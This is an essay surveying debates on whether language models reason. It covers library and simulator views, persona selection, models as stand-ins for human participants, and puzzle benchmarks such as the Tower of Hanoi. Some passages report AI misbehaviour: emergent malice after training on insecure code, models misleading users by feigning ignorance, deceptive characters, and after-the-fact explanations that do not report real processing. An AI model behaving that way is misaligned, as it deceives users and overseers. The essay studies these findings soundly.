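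Unlike a library, a model also reorganises its contents. Farrell and colleagues liken this to the way a market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. The summary is useful, but nobody can recover all the original information from it. They think that individual people can also test their beliefs against the world, revise them and form new goals. They don't rule out machines that do the same, but in 2025 they thought all existing systems were very far from it. Assistants that run code come a little closer to this, and to Shanahan's model case of belief.

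Shalizi, one of the four authors, explains in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) how a memory can respond to a question that isn't in it. He points to smoothing, the statistical practice of treating different but similar cases alike. Smoothing lets a model treat the question about the $51 coat like others about discounts, even if that question wasn't in its training data, and it also determines which differences the model ignores.

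Smoothing alone doesn't establish Shalizi's conclusion that the models are not reasoning systems. A model that learned to ignore the colour of the coat, the currency and the wording, but never the price or the discount, would treat cases as similar exactly when the same rule applied to them. It would then be hard to say how its smoothing differed from having the rule. Calling models cultural technologies doesn't show how close real ones come to this.

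### Libraries, librarians and Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the library view, then raise a problem for it. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did, although the photocopier has no beliefs or intentions. They call this derivative reference. If language models are like libraries, everything they write must get its meaning from people in a similar way.

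Lederman and Mahowald argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can get its meaning from existing text. They imagine a simple program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with another from its data, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words get their meanings from earlier uses and its structure comes from the original sentence. They argue that language models do something similar on a larger scale, since the models turn intelligible text into new intelligible text and would presumably turn gibberish into gibberish.

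New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", a member of the Committee of Public Safety who was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the reference can't come from earlier uses of the name. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a purer case, in which a model draws a new picture with typed characters and names its parts, but they assume that models can do this and do not test it.

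Perhaps "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because the user intends the name to refer to whoever fits the description. But Lederman and Mahowald think it would still refer to him if the same request appeared by chance in a randomly generated prompt. They find it more promising to appeal to the reader's understanding. Yet a reader can also understand a sentence that the wind has drawn in sand, and they don't think such a sentence means anything.

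Lederman and Mahowald suggest it would be simpler to say that the model intends the name "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This also predicts how the model will answer further questions about Marion Starlight. Interpretationism, a view associated with Dennett's intentional stance, would count this as evidence that the model really has beliefs and intentions, which would make it more like a librarian than a library. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that the model has these beliefs and intentions.

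A defender of the library view has a reply that seems at least as good as the ones Lederman and Mahowald reject. The training text contains many pseudonyms, along with descriptions that show whom they stand for. A model could reproduce this practice, and "Marion Starlight" would then get its reference from the surrounding description, whose words already refer derivatively. Lederman and Mahowald would probably object that each such addition complicates the library view. That is a fair objection, but a single addition does not seem too much. Their argument is not directly about reasoning, but if they are right about intentions, it would weaken the objection that language models cannot reason because they have no beliefs.

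### What the memory view predicts

If language models work by approximate retrieval, they should do best on problems that resemble their training text. Farrell and colleagues expect them to be least accurate in rare or entirely new situations. Changing the names in a problem should also lower their accuracy, even if the logic stays the same. When Kambhampati's group disguised the names of the actions and objects in planning problems, GPT-4's success rate fell steeply, whereas such changes don't hinder standard planning programs. The size of the drop matters because people also find familiar material easier to reason about, so a small drop would have been weak evidence of retrieval.

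It would count against the view if models stayed accurate under such changes, particularly on problems much longer than any in the training text. It would also count against it if models reliably checked their own work on unfamiliar problems, or if researchers found a general procedure inside a network. But Kambhampati's position risks becoming impossible to disprove. He says that if further training on planning problems improved a model's plans, this would only turn planning into retrieval, and someone could say the same about any improvement. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide before a test which problems are too different from the training text for retrieval to work.

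The view also predicts that a trace could help by prompting recall, whether or not it contains a valid argument. Dickson (2026), in *GPT-5, Gemini-3 recall lost facts via reasoning*, reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion that fits this prediction. It found that these models had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but could not recall about a third without extra reasoning. When models wrote more before answering, they recalled up to 65% of the facts they could not recall directly. This suggests that many errors came from failed recall, and that the memory is fuller than "non-veridical" might imply. But the study tested facts, which can simply be remembered, so it doesn't show that traces work the same way for mathematical problems.

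### Whether new proofs can come from memory

Mathematical results such as the unit distance proof of 2026 are a problem for the memory view, because nobody can remember a proof that did not yet exist. If recombining old material can produce a new proof, "memory" no longer seems to have its usual meaning, and "retrieval" seems to describe something much closer to reasoning.

Kambhampati partly accepts this. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, he placed approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. He compared a trace to the words people mumble to jog their memory, which can help even if the words themselves hardly matter. He also doubts that a model would describe its reasoning step by step before giving a solution, because its training makes that much harder than guessing the solution. He thinks models have improved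 most in mathematics and programming because checkable answers provide good training signals there. A model can learn from many examples of what the steps look like and put together a plausible result, which someone can then verify.

Many systems do work with a verifier, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which uses the theorem-proving program Lean. But when the magazine asked whether Lean had checked the model's intermediate results for the unit distance proof, Bubeck implied that it had not, since humans don't use Lean when they reason. If so, the model found the proof without the external verifier that LLM-Modulo calls for, although its training may have used verifiers.

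"Retrieval" does not explain how the model found a proof that worked, because known mathematical ideas can be combined in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of them useless. Kambhampati can still say that the proof was a very good guess. In his 2024 essay, he accepted that people also rely on patterns and hunches, but said that this amounts to reasoning only if they can establish from first principles that the hunch is correct. That suggests a better test than whether the word "memory" fits. A single correct proof does not show that a model can pass it, because the model would also have to reject plausible proofs that fail.

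## The case for treating language models as simulators

If someone asks an assistant what it thinks of a new tax, it will usually answer in the first person. On the simulator view, that opinion belongs to a character the language model generates, much as an opinion in a novel belongs to someone in the story. The model itself has no opinion about the tax.

### A model and its characters

People who experimented with early language models were calling them simulators on internet forums in 2022. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea more carefully in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They first consider a base model whose text begins as a conversation with a polite, knowledgeable assistant. A good continuation is whatever such an assistant would write next. They use "simulator" for the network together with the program that picks tokens from its probabilities, and "simulacra"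 for the characters in the resulting text.

Characters can have properties that the simulator lacks. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, compares a strict version of this view to physics. People have goals even though the laws of physics, which govern everything they do, have none.

Calling the model an actor would be slightly misleading, because actors usually know their part before they go on stage. Shanahan and colleagues think a model is more like a performer in improvised theatre. At any point many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out. In symbols, with c standing for a possible character:

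P(next token | text) = Σ P(c | text) × P(next token | c, text)

Suppose the text is a school worksheet about discounts, and its writer is equally likely to be a careful or a careless pupil. Say careless pupils wrongly add the percentage back 80% of the time and careful ones 5% of the time. The chance of this mistake in the first exercise is then 42.5%. If the worksheet already gives $24 as the original price of the $20 shirt, the probability that the writer is careless rises to about 94%, and the chance of the same mistake in the next exercise rises to about 76%.

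A base model that could easily divide 51 by 0.85 might therefore still write $58.65 for the coat, because this pupil probably would. The wrong answer would be a good simulation of the pupil. Anyone who tests a base model's reasoning has to consider which character the prompt suggests.

The formula doesn't show that the network contains characters, since one can write any set of probabilities as a sum of this kind. Shanahan and colleagues offer the vocabulary as a way to describe and predict what a model writes, and they take no position on whether the network represents characters.

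### Twenty questions without an object

"Role play with large language models" illustrates the simulator view with the game of twenty questions. A user tells a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. A human player would choose an object and stick to it. The chatbot only has to produce answers that fit its earlier ones, so it can play the game without choosing an object.

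Suppose a chatbot's answers so far in a guessing game fit an orange, a lemon and a grapefruit, and it would name them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The user gives up, and the chatbot names the orange. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name the lemon. Over ten attempts, the user should expect about five oranges, three lemons and two grapefruits, whereas a player who had really chosen the orange would name it every time.

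Varying replies in this test are good evidence that the chatbot had not settled on an object. Ten identical replies are weaker evidence that it had, because one object could have been much more probable than the rest.

In this guessing game, the model's statement "I was thinking of an orange" would be false, even though all its earlier answers fit an orange. The model would write it because a player could plausibly say it at that point, but the model never chose an orange earlier. When a user asks a model how it reached some other answer, the explanation may likewise be plausible text rather than a report of what happened.

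Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that the chatbot could easily overcome this by recording an object in a monologue hidden from the user. A reasoning model can do so in its trace. If the trace contains "orange" and stays in the text for the rest of the game, the object is fixed and the model's later answers can depend on it. The example therefore applies much better to the chatbots of 2023 than to a reasoning model that keeps its trace.

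### Who holds the opinion

A model whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup will answer "France" when asked who the champions are. Shanahan and colleagues think the model is playing a helpful, truthful character who believes this, because a knowledgeable person in 2018 would have. They deny that the model itself literally believes it.

They also suggest how to distinguish deception from other kinds of falsehood. If the model is making something up, asking the same question repeatedly should produce very different answers. If it is playing an honest character with outdated information, the answers should stay much the same. A deceptive character may be consistent within one conversation but not across several. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only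 its age, so one person could expose the dealer by posing as both buyers and comparing the answers.

On this account, "it thinks so" is false of the model but true of the character, in roughly the way that "Sherlock Holmes thinks so" is true. When the answer changes with every attempt, the statement may not be true of the character either. Someone who takes the intentional stance would object that a stable, predictable opinion is a belief, whoever is supposed to hold it. The comparison with fiction also works less well once the character can send emails or spend money. Shanahan and colleagues admit that, in such cases, the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does so looks "a little moot".

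Still, it can matter whether a sentence is about the model or the character it simulates. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can generate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers then train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to generate an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, "It doesn't know who won" would be true of Bob but false of the model, in the sense that the model still has the information stored. The user would be misled even though Bob wasn't lying.

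In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, advised users to think of language models as simulators rather than entities. He suggested asking a model which group of people would be good at exploring a topic and what they would say, instead of asking what the model itself thinks. He argued that "there is no 'you'", because the model hasn't thought about the topic over time and formed its own opinions in the way people do.

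Karpathy's advice is sensible for someone who wants a range of views. As an argument about thinking, it depends heavily on the phrase "over time". A person can form an opinion in five minutes about a question they have never considered, and a reasoning model may write several pages about a topic before it answers. Karpathy also accepts that a model addressed as "you" answers with some personality, which he says comes from the statistics of its fine-tuning data.

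### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Even if a language model is only simulating a character who thinks, the thinking might be real. A program that simulates someone multiplying 347 by 28, and gets 9,716 by the right steps, has actually multiplied the numbers, whereas a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. So it matters whether making an inference is more like multiplication or more like a storm in this respect.

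A model could write a story in which Maria is asked to multiply 347 by 28, closes her eyes and then announces "9,716". The story describes a calculation but doesn't contain one. The network may have worked out the number internally, recalled it or produced it by chance. Alternatively, the model could have Maria write that 347 × 20 is 6,940, that 347 × 8 is 2,776, and that the total is 9,716. If the total depends on the two products, a calculation has taken place even though Maria is invented.

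The same goes for reasoning in the process sense. Someone who simulates a valid inference step by step has made one, provided each step depends on the steps that are supposed to support it. Marks and colleagues use the same multiplication as an example of a method a network could learn from training on prediction.

But a simulator can also appear to reason without reasoning. The simulator view gives no way to tell whether the network has detected a mistake or is only producing a convincing portrayal of someone noticing one.

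Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, treats simulated thinking like a simulated storm, which isn't a real storm. He considers it a category mistake to confuse a model of the mind with a mind, and compares language models to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules. His argument is convincing for pain or fear but less so for arithmetic, since few people would say that a pocket calculator can't add because it doesn't understand the numerals. Lin may be right about reasoning in the full sense, but the comparison with storms can't establish this, because functionalists would say that grasping an argument, like adding, is a matter of what a system does.

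### Whether training leaves only one character

So far the simulator view fits base models better than the assistants people use. Developers train an assistant to be helpful, honest and polite in every conversation, and it usually ends up with a recognisable manner and fairly steady preferences. If the same character always appears, there seems little point in calling it one of many. Shanahan and colleagues limited their account to base models for this reason, and warned that the distinction between simulator and characters might start to break down with further training.

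An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the assistant's preferences at least partly influence what a language model writes, even when it is continuing a user's message. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a message in which a user offered one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the task was to calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice. If it landed tails, the task was to help poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it strongly favoured the outcome that the assistant would prefer. The base model that Anthropic had trained it from typically gave each outcome about 50%, as an accurate simulator of coin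 tosses should.

The assistant's preferences had spread beyond its own lines into the user's message. Marks and colleagues think the character's traits may have spread to everything the model generates, or the model itself may have acquired preferences, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The persona selection model is a version of the simulator view. In this view, a network learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant", which is stable but still a character.

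Some of the evidence for this view comes from training that had surprisingly wide effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This makes more sense if each example was evidence about what sort of character would write such code without being asked than if training changed only the model's coding habits. The wider effect disappeared when the researchers changed the training prompts so that the user explicitly requested insecure code. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* similarly reports that training a model on wrong answers to maths problems made it malicious, given to flattery and prone to inventing facts, as well as inaccurate.

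The Assistant's mistakes also suggest that it comes from human text. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Developers had no apparent reason to train it to write that.

Marks and colleagues can also explain failures, perhaps a little too easily. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its trace that this was correct and then began its answer with "No". They suggest that the network was trying to portray a character about whom it had learned contradictory things. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour counts as good simulation and everything else counts as bad simulation, nothing the model does could count against the theory. They do accept that text serving some purpose other than portraying the character would be evidence against it.

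Reasoning models may provide such evidence, because their training rewards correct answers even if the trace resembles nothing a character would write. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities rather than reveal old ones. They say their theory did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when this kind of training grew considerably, but they present this only as an impression.

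They also leave open what role the trace plays for the network. It could be the Assistant's private thoughts, in which case being in character would affect what the model writes there. Or it could be intermediate text that helps the network produce the Assistant's reply, in which case the character might have little influence on it. "The Assistant is thinking" would describe the first case naturally but would be misleading in the second.

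### Using models in place of people

If language models can simulate people, psychologists might be able to run experiments on the simulations. A researcher would describe a person to the model, present a scenario and ask the model to fill in a questionnaire. Dillion and colleagues encouraged this idea in 2023 by showing that GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

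Lin objects to replacing human participants and lists six fallacies behind the proposal:

- Equating token prediction with human intelligence, which depends on a body and a social life.
- Assuming that a model answers like the average person. Developers try to make models better than average, and the training text over-represents educated people in rich Western countries.
- Taking a match between a model's answers and people's answers as an explanation of how people think. A digital clock and a mechanical clock show the same time by different means.
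- Treating fluent text as evidence of beliefs and feelings.
- Asking a model to answer as "a Black woman", say, as though that settled what someone would think.
- Using models as the main source of evidence about the human mind, when researchers still need people to check the results.

The assumption about the average person causes a practical problem. Lin reports that GPT-4 outperformed people on the bat-and-ball problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. A model that reliably answers 5 cents can't stand in for human participants when a psychologist wants to study why people say 10. Lin also cites a finding that "let's think step by step" improved models' performance on reasoning tasks but not people's, which suggests that models and people solved the problems differently.

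Researchers can't trust simulated answers until they have compared them with real ones, but once they have the real answers they no longer need the simulated ones. A defender could reply that researchers can check the model's answers to some questions and then use it for similar ones. This is reasonable if the model's accuracy carries over to the new questions. Lin himself accepts models as supplementary tools for playing roles and modelling mental processes, as long as researchers test them against human data.

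### When one letter changes the meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, doubt that accuracy carries over. They expect a model to treat two scenarios alike if the words are similar, even if the meanings are not. To test this, they took 30 of the moral scenarios that Dillion and colleagues had used and changed a few words, or even one letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. These are some of the average ratings from people and from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with negative numbers for actions judged wrong:

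| What person X did, with the change after the slash | People, before and after | GPT-4o mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame / shave him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator door before an elderly neighbor / mosquito could get in | −2.36, 1.22 | −3.47, −3.28 |
| Paid off debts before buying things for themselves / food for their children | 2.56, −0.32 | 3.70, 3.81 |
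| Copied a classmate's exam answer sheet / notes about the exam | −2.24, −1.27 | −3.80, −2.37 |

In the first three cases people changed their judgment considerably and the model hardly did. In the last case the model's rating changed more than people's, so it doesn't always ignore small changes. Some of the new sentences are odd enough that a model might treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame". Even then it would be a poor substitute for the participants, who evidently read the sentence as written.

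The averages also don't show how much the ratings varied. People disagreed about the shaving of the elder, and their ratings had a standard deviation of 2.26. The model gave nearly the same rating every time, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, so stronger models may well do better on these sentences. But Schröder and colleagues also found notable discrepancies with Centaur, a model built specifically to predict human behaviour.

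### Centaur and its critics

In *Centaur* (2024), Binz and colleagues introduced a model of the same name. They described 160 psychology experiments in words so that a language model could take part, then further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on about 10 million responses that people had given in those experiments. Schröder and colleagues quote them as claiming that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

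*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur appears to predict the decisions of some participants in the test data and that it does remarkably well on its developers' "cognitive decathlon", a benchmark for predicting behaviour. The paper objects to treating such success as a sign that the model and people share underlying mechanisms. It also calls for a careful look at the training data, since a fine-tuned model may succeed largely because it has seen similar material.

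*Not Even Wrong* (2025) questions the comparison between Centaur and people, because people took part in the original experiments while Centaur received verbal descriptions of them. Watching shapes move on a screen may be a different task from reading about them, but nobody had tested people on the verbal versions to find out. The paper suggests giving people exactly what Centaur received, with 90% of the material for training and 10% for the test. No participant could read millions of other people's responses first, so the proposal also shows how much Centaur's training differed from the participants' preparation.

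Schröder and colleagues summarise a more general argument by van Rooij and colleagues, who proved that it is computationally infeasible to find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. Centaur must therefore fail on some inputs. A psychologist could still use an imperfect simulation if it were clear where it went wrong, but nobody knows this in advance for new experiments, which are the ones worth running.

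Bowers and colleagues think that Centaur is unlikely to help explain human cognition. They argue that it had not faced difficult tests, that it lacks the limits of human cognition and so can behave in ways no person would, and that it is unclear how to extract a psychological theory from it. The second point is especially relevant to reasoning. People lose track halfway through a long calculation partly because human memory is limited, but a model might learn to predict the resulting mistakes without having any such limit. Centaur's defenders could still use it to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, and then look for simpler theories that predict it equally well. Those theories would then provide the explanation, and researchers would need human participants to test them.

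## Tests of performance on reasoning tasks

A high score on well-known problems is weak evidence that a language model can work out the answers. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati discusses a question that job interviewers used to ask, why manhole covers are round. He points out that interviewers may have learned something about the first candidates they asked, but that a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised on lists of interview questions. A language model's training text may contain more such lists than any candidate could read.

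### The same problem in other words

Researchers try to get around this by changing a problem's surface while keeping its structure. For example, they can restate a block-stacking problem and its rules with invented words in place of "block", "pick up" and "stack". A program that derives its plan from the rules should do just as well as before, while one that recalls plans from similar texts should do worse. Højer's transformation invariance is a formal version of this idea.

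Accuracy may fall on the disguised problems partly because the new wording is harder to follow. A steady score is weaker evidence of reasoning once the disguised problems have been public for a few years, since they may be in the training text too.

Kambhampati's group began testing models on planning problems in 2022. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the ordinary block-stacking problems and far fewer of those with disguised wording. Reasoning models did much better. In the group's 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones without a verifier. The gap was still large, but recalling familiar wording could hardly have been enough to solve half of the disguised problems.

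The gap seems to have narrowed since. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro maintained its high performance on disguised block-stacking problems, and cites comparable results for GPT-5 and DeepSeek's R1. Gemini's traces grew longer in proportion to the number of steps needed to follow a tower from block to block. The paper interprets this as a sign of systematic step-by-step reasoning, which is reasonable, though a model could also write more about a bigger problem without using what it wrote to solve it.

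Apple researchers led by Iman Mirzadeh applied the same idea to school arithmetic in 2024. Their test, GSM-Symbolic, turns questions from a popular set into templates with changeable names and numbers. Accuracy usually fell a little when only the numbers changed, and much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Such remarks lowered accuracy by about 65 percentage points for the worst-affected model and about 17 for o1-preview. A pupil might make the same mistake by assuming that the teacher had some reason to mention the small kiwis, which is also a habit learned from worksheets and unrelated to how many kiwis Oliver has.

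Some newer models still have this weakness, at least when they answer without first writing a reasoning trace. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concluded that they respond to how a problem looks rather than what it requires. None used extended-reasoning mode, so the result does not contradict the findings about Gemini 3 Pro's planning. It suggests that models from the same company could pass or fail a surface-change test depending on whether they write a trace first.

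### Apple's four puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), also at Apple, made puzzles bigger while keeping the rules the same, rather than rewording problems of a fixed length. They distrusted the usual mathematics tests, partly because models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, while people did better. One possible reason is that the models' training text included the older problems.

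They used four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty space between them. They must swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over a checker of the other colour. With n checkers of each colour, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
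- **River Crossing.** Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** This is a version of the block-stacking problem that Kambhampati's group used.

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a trace, and compared DeepSeek's R1 with V3, its counterpart without the extra training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. In the main comparisons, models had 25 attempts at each size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it included an illegal move.

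On the smallest puzzles, the models that wrote no trace did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On the largest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although they had plenty of tokens left.

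Claude's traces followed a similar pattern. On easy puzzles, it often wrote a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it tended to find the correct solution late, after several wrong attempts, and on the hardest puzzles it never found one.

Claude was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Its first mistake in River Crossing could come as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river crossings, which would fit the view that models work by recalling their training data. However, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Someone who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi never has to search for the next move, while even a short river crossing may take some trial and error.

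### Why critics blamed the length of the answer

To move a tower of n disks, one first moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves those n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer.

In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) estimated that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down one move. Ignoring the trace and any other text, this gives:

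| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

No model could have written out the solution for 13 disks within the limit of 64,000 tokens, however well it understood the puzzle. The solution for 15 disks is five times the limit. It was unfair to score these cases as failures of reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed towers of more than 12 disks.

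But most of the models had collapsed with fewer than nine disks, when the list of moves needed only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can explain unfinished lists but not illegal moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first illegal move typically came within about the first 100 of the 1,023 moves for ten disks, and around move 40 of the 255 for eight.

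Other experiments also suggest that output limits are not the main cause of failure. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse and struggled with as few as four disks, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models a limit of 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle. No answer was cut off, and the paper concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint.

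In his other experiment, Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of writing out the solution themselves. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The models evidently had the general method available in some form. But this program is a standard textbook exercise, so they may have recalled it, and the experiment doesn't show that they could carry out the method themselves.

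### River crossings with no solution

Lawsen also found a clear mistake in the river-crossing test. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases, so a model would fail them even if it correctly answered that they were impossible.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from the revised paper, explaining that larger groups need a boat that holds four, which changes the puzzle. They also noted that the models had mostly failed at three pairs, which can be solved, so removing the impossible cases does not change the main result for this puzzle.

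Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the river-crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble when the boat held two people, whereas the models Apple tested had failed with three pairs and a boat that size. Gemini also solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four.

The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-seat boat allows a simple solution. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and this repeats until everyone is across. No actor is separated from their agent, and the solution takes 197 crossings. Gemini had more difficulty with four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where no such simple pattern works. A longer puzzle can therefore be easier than a shorter one, as Lawsen had argued about puzzles in general.

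### Many small mistakes or a failure to understand

Suppose a model gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the tower. Its chance of getting every move right is 0.99 raised to the number of moves, which is 73% for five disks, 28% for seven, 8% for eight and 0.6% for nine. A graph of these figures would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

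*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes an explanation of this sort. In its experiment, models had to give the first moves for a tower of ten disks. The disks had random labels instead of numbers in order of size, so a memorised solution would not have helped. Accuracy fell as the number of requested moves grew, in the same pattern that Shojaee and colleagues had seen. The results fitted a formula for accumulating small random errors, and the paper concludes that the models' reasoning had not failed.

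This seems a better explanation than a sudden loss of understanding, but a constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, yet got past move 100 with 10. Larger towers may make each move harder because there is more to track. Random token choice isn't the only source of mistakes. When Shojaee and colleagues made R1 always pick the most probable token, it still collapsed, and slightly earlier.

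The mathbabe blog post *We should not describe LRM's as "thinking"* (2025) takes a harsher view. It argues that the rule for ten disks is the same as for nine, so a solver that fails only at ten has not understood it. The blogger's 16-year-old son worked out the general method in about three minutes, but he didn't have to write out every move, as the models did. In Lawsen's experiment, the models could supply the method too. A fair comparison would have the son list all 1,023 moves for ten disks without a mistake, and he might well fail.

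Shojaee and colleagues gave the models the method for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, and accuracy hardly improved. For the Tower of Hanoi, this result would be expected if the models already had the method but made mistakes in following it. For Checker Jumping, the supplied method was to try possible moves and back up from dead ends, so the models still had to find nearly all of the solution themselves. The experiment therefore shows that the models were bad at carrying out long procedures, but it does not show that they failed to understand them.

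### Whether newer models still fail

Bubeck, of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem that Apple found. He added that "it would be interesting to revisit those results", which suggests that he was not relying on a published repeat of the experiment. No independent group seems to have published a test of his claim either.

The nearest experiment with the same kind of puzzle is in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), by Utsho, Ameen and colleagues. They tested six slightly older models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles, and report high accuracy on small puzzles and sharp falls on larger ones, often of more than 50%. They expected true algorithmic reasoning to get worse gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, so they take the sharp falls as evidence of pattern matching.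 But they also give the formula that multiplies the chances of success at every move. As the 99% example shows, under that formula accuracy falls steeply even for a model that follows the right procedure with occasional slips.

In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) tested newer models, but on a different task. The model has to work out the next term of a hidden logical formula from the terms it already has and 32 examples. It must first cancel out the effect of the known terms on each example. With 127 known terms, about half of them active in any one example, this means checking roughly 2,000 small conditions. The chance of guessing the missing term is 1 in 220.

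Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all ten problems with 15 known terms, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered six of ten. With 127 known terms, each model got 3 of 100. When the models could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol got 50 of 50 and Claude Opus 4.8 got 49 of 50. Newer models can therefore still fail at long computations without tools, although these results do not show that they would fail at the Tower of Hanoi.

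Koplow and colleagues found that two smaller models needed to run code, even when they already had a working program. They let the models solve a problem with code, left the successful program in the text, and then prevented them from running code for the next problem. The models' accuracy fell to below 1%. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi had involved the same gap between having a procedure and carrying it out.

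Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools, comparing them to integration software in an exam meant to test whether students understand integration. That makes sense if the aim is to test the model alone. But a person who writes a correct program for an unfamiliar problem has usually done some reasoning, even if a computer does the arithmetic. In the performance sense, a model with a code interpreter can pass a test that the model alone fails, so reports of scores should describe the system tested.

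### From puzzles to new mathematics

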